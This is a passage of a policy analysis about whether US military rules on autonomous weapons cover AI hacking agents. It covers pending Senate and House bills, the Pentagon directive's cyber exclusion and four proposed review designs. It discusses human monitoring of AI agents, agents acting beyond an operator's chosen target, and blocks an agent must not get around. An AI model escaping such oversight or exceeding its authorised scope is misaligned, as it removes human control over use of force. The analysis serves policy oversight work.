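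Three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new version of the directive. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the department's latest plans for autonomous weapons without mentioning one. The Pentagon could have issued an update without publishing it, but both earlier versions were public. The law also entitles the defence committees to a briefing within 30 days of any change, so a rewrite would be hard to keep secret for long. The 2023 directive, including the cyber exclusion, still seems to be in force.

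The update must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which an official could cite for or against including cyber systems. The White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and adding a whole class of systems to the directive might look like a new barrier. But it also wants rigorous testing of the AI that agencies adopt, with no exception for hacking tools.

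The Pentagon will most likely keep the exclusion, because it can comply with the order without changing that part of the directive. The department's current work on autonomy is also mostly about drones, as it was in 2012. Its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to start operating by October 2027, is meant to rapidly build "unmanned capabilities". This focus on drones is only weak evidence that the exclusion will stay, since a different office may be writing the update.

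The yearly review could matter more in the long run. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated six months after it is written. Horowitz said in 2023 that the Pentagon saw no need to add cyber "at this time", and under the old schedule nobody had to reconsider that for a decade. Now somebody has to review the directive every year, though not necessarily its exclusion of cyber systems.

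### The dispute with Anthropic

The rewrite came after a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the order implied that the Pentagon would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

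Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the Pentagon's use of AI in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro had already caused tension over these safeguards. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

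NSPM-11 adopted the Pentagon's position on vendors. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or block its use. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed.

Hacking does not seem to have been a main issue in the dispute, but the outcome affects hacking agents. A vendor's restrictions can prevent some uses of a model even where no Pentagon rule does. If vendors must accept every lawful use, the only remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies. The public policies contain little about testing hacking agents. A vendor's ban on "fully autonomous weapons" might not have covered hacking tools anyway, since they would be excluded if the contract used the directive's scope.

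### The Senate bill would cover lethal hacking tools

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons in its version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. It approved the bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review process into law. As Liang describes it, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

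Liang reports that this text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. The Coons–Reed bill defines an autonomous weapon system almost exactly as the directive does and copies most of its exclusions, but changes the one for cyber. It would exempt autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities only if they are "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature".

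The committee's version probably has the same exception, because its section 1647 has the same title as the main section of the Coons–Reed bill (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). But the committee also took substantial parts from another bill, so it could have changed the wording on cyber.

The "non-lethal" exception would leave out most of the cases that make review attractive. It would probably exempt a worm like Stuxnet, which wrecks centrifuges without killing anyone. It would probably also exempt something like NotPetya, which did billions of dollars in damage, if officials judged it only by its direct effect on computers. None of the hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved lethal tools.

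The bill would also be hard to apply to the hypothetical grid agent, which cuts power to a naval base. The bill does not define "lethal" or specify who decides whether a system is lethal. The agent would be exempt if only its purpose counted, but perhaps not if officials also considered deaths the blackout might cause.

Elsewhere, the bill sorts autonomous weapons into two levels by the risk to human life if they fail. That would be a better test for a hacking agent, because a malfunction could make an otherwise harmless agent dangerous. But a developer who had judged the agent non-lethal "in nature" would not have to assign it a level.

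### How the Senate review would work

Under the Coons–Reed bill, a lethal hacking tool would go through a different process from the directive's. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering would make both decisions, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before the weapon was fielded. Review by one official instead of three might be faster, but the Under Secretary for Policy, whose office has run the directive's process, would lose the power to block a weapon.

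The first review would also come earlier, before prototyping. That could be a large change for hacking tools, because a working prototype may differ little from the finished program.

Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", a term the bill does not define. A developer could argue that an agent with a new AI model is a variant of the old one. That would avoid repeated approvals, but the change most likely to alter the agent's behaviour might then not need a new approval. The Pentagon's testing director could still order tests of the updated agent, but the office may struggle to carry them out because, Liang notes, the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

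Personnel would have to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use. They could not easily do this with an agent that stays silent inside an enemy network. The bill allows an exception if the Secretary finds, after a review, that the unmonitored weapon is safer and more reliable than approved alternatives under continuous supervision. The Secretary would have to notify the defence committees, and any one of them could stop the exception by objecting within 30 days. Congress has no such power under the existing cyber reporting laws.

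The bill could require review of far more cyber systems than its cyber exception suggests. It covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, but never defines the term, so an agent that only copies files could count. On the natural reading, the exceptions for non-lethal cyber capabilities and for systems that are not weapons exempt such an agent. However, the bill lists these exceptions as categories of "autonomous weapon systems", so a lawyer could argue that they exempt the agent only from the rules for weapons, not from those for AI.

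This argument has some merit, because exempting every autonomous system that isn't a weapon would leave much less for the AI review to cover. But accepting it would bring nearly every AI hacking agent under review, and senators who wrote an exception for non-lethal cyber tools seem very unlikely to have intended that. The committee or the full Congress would need to fix the wording.

The exceptions also do not apply to the bill's outright prohibitions. The bill would still bar an exempt hacking agent from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, or from monitoring people in the United States without a warrant unless another law allowed it.

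Other sections of the Senate bill might also affect hacking agents. Section 1642 concerns security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents, but such standards usually protect a system from attackers, so they might do little to stop an agent from attacking the wrong network. Section 1607 changes the quarterly reports on cyber operations. Section 1653 deals with human oversight of the use of force, and could be more relevant if it covers cyber operations that amount to a use of force and has no cyber exception of its own.

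### The House bill and other proposals in Congress

According to Liang, the House text would require the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but it is less detailed and leaves more to the department's discretion. Neither Liang nor Inside Unmanned Systems mentions a cyber provision in it. A requirement of this kind would let the Pentagon continue to decide whether to exclude cyber systems.

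Several separate bills start from definitions like the directive's:

- Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, parts of which went into the committee's text, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets by itself.
- Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would cover weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. With "or" in place of "and", a weapon system that only finds targets could qualify.
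- The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which Representative Don Beyer and three colleagues introduced in the House on 16 July, is about human command responsibility for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

These general definitions are broad enough to include a hacking tool that counts as a weapon system, but an exception elsewhere in a bill could still exclude it, as the directive's does.

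Beyer's bill appears to be the bipartisan one that Axios described the next day. It would require human oversight or approval of any "intentionally lethal" use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defence. For five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. The oversight rule would apply to few cyber operations, because few are meant to kill. It also governs how people use a weapon, so it would not by itself require anyone to test an agent beforehand.

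None of this had become law by early December 2026, as far as the public record shows. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a Senate vote to end debate on taking up the bill failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes normally needed. Senate leaders tried again later that month. The House had apparently passed its version by 22 July, since the action recorded for that day usually follows a vote on passage.

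Congress had still not finished the bill in the autumn. On 6 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees. In November, *Defense, 2027*, a budget summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number. The two chambers usually negotiate a final text, so negotiators could narrow or drop the Senate's rules for autonomous weapons. If Congress does not finish before its term ends in early January 2027, both chambers' bills lapse.

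If the Coons–Reed exception became law, it would override the directive's exclusion for lethal hacking tools. It would not stop the Pentagon from reviewing non-lethal ones too.

### Outside proposals for the rewrite say little about cyber

Published advice to the Pentagon has mostly concerned definitions. Tan argued in Just Security in July that the directive needs an update, not an overhaul, and did not discuss the cyber exclusion. The CSIS proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system does not mention the exclusion either.

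Some of Tan's examples apply to hacking agents anyway. In one, a commander sends drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one, or whether the commander's decision covered only the formation. An operator who selects a network for an agent to attack has the same problem if the network's owner moves some services to other servers before the agent breaks in. The directive would need to specify how far the agent may follow them.

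Tan also asks the Pentagon to explain where "agentic warfare" belongs. The company Scale AI uses this term for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. That definition comes close to describing an AI hacking agent, but Tan is thinking mainly of agents that help commanders plan. If the Pentagon added a rule for agentic systems without changing paragraph 1.1.b, hacking agents would still be outside the directive.

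Tan also notes that the military can use a weapon capable of autonomy as a semi-autonomous one. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. Hacking agents are harder to classify because the difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous use might be a single setting that makes the agent ask for permission. Reviewers would need to know who can change that setting.

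Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He saw more value in a law that keeps people central to decisions about force. Such a law would help only with hacking agents that use force.

### Four ways to bring hacking agents under review

The Pentagon could make any of the four changes below without waiting for Congress. The table applies them to the three invented agents: one that copies documents, one that shuts down an army's supply servers, and one that cuts the power to a naval base.

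| Design | Who would decide? | File-copying agent | Logistics agent | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the exclusion | Three senior officials, if the tool needs senior review | Not covered | Covered, probably without senior review | Covered, probably with senior review |
| Delete it only for destructive tools | The same officials | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered, if cutting power counts as destructive |
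| Write a separate cyber directive | An official with cyber expertise | Covered, if the Pentagon includes spying tools | Covered | Covered |
| Add an autonomy check to existing procedures | Service lawyers, then whoever approves the mission | Checked at mission approval | Checked twice | Checked twice |

Deleting the exclusion would be the simplest change to write. It would answer the complaint that nobody has to test a hacking weapon as a weapon before the military fields it. Any hacking agent that went through senior review would also appear in the yearly report to Congress on autonomous weapons.

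The objections about fit and time would remain, and agents used for spying would stay outside the directive. The Pentagon could improve the fit by issuing guidance on how the rules apply to software, but that would mean writing much of a separate cyber policy.

**Ending the exclusion only for destructive cyber tools** would address the objection that most military hacking uses no force. Senior officials would review few cases, and defensive programs that only block malware could continue as before.

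The result would then depend on the definition of "destructive". The Coons–Reed bill's standard, lethality, would exclude most sabotage. A standard of physical damage would cover Stuxnet but could miss NotPetya. The list of AI malware in the White House's 2024 framework would work better because it accounted for what a program might do without supervision as well as its intended effect.

An agent that can both spy and sabotage would still be a problem. One remedy could be to classify it by the most destructive action its software allows. Developers who wanted to avoid senior review would then have to block the destructive commands and show in tests that the agent could not get around the block.

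**A separate directive on autonomy in cyber operations** could fit the technology much better. It could limit agents by network and type of equipment, approve a class of agents so that developers can add new exploits, and cover spying without calling it a use of force. The Pentagon's top civilian for cyber policy could be in charge, provided that an independent tester supplied the evidence. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range for national security uses, which the tester might be able to use.

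This option is the slowest and the most likely to face the difficulty that made Scharre's group leave cyber out in 2012. Even which office should lead may be unsettled, since section 905 of the Senate bill concerns responsibility for cyber matters in the Secretary's office. Still, officials agreed on the 2024 framework's safeguards for AI malware.

A separate directive would also create two risks: the reviewers might be too close to the people who want the tools they review, and the Pentagon might classify the whole policy. Congress would have to extend its reporting rules to cover the new directive.

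**Adding an autonomy check to existing procedures** would be the quickest option. A developer submitting a tool for legal review would attach a test record showing which AI model the agent uses, how often it broke its limits and what it does when it loses contact. Before approving a mission, an official would have to confirm that the model had not changed since the tests. Few additional people would learn about the tool, and new exploits would not have to wait for an under secretary's approval.

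The test record might not keep an unreliable agent out of use unless the Pentagon gave someone the power to reject agents that are lawful but unreliable. A spying agent might not get a legal review at all, because the Air Force's 2011 rule exempted such tools. Officials would also still judge one mission at a time unless someone combined the records. The incident database in the Senate bill could do that if it included cyber tools.

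The Pentagon could combine these designs. For example, the Secretary could order an autonomy check by memo and keep it in place while officials negotiated a cyber directive. But the department's Barrier Removal Board can waive a rule that exists only as Pentagon policy. Congress could prevent that by writing the requirement to test hacking agents into law and leaving the technical details to the Pentagon.
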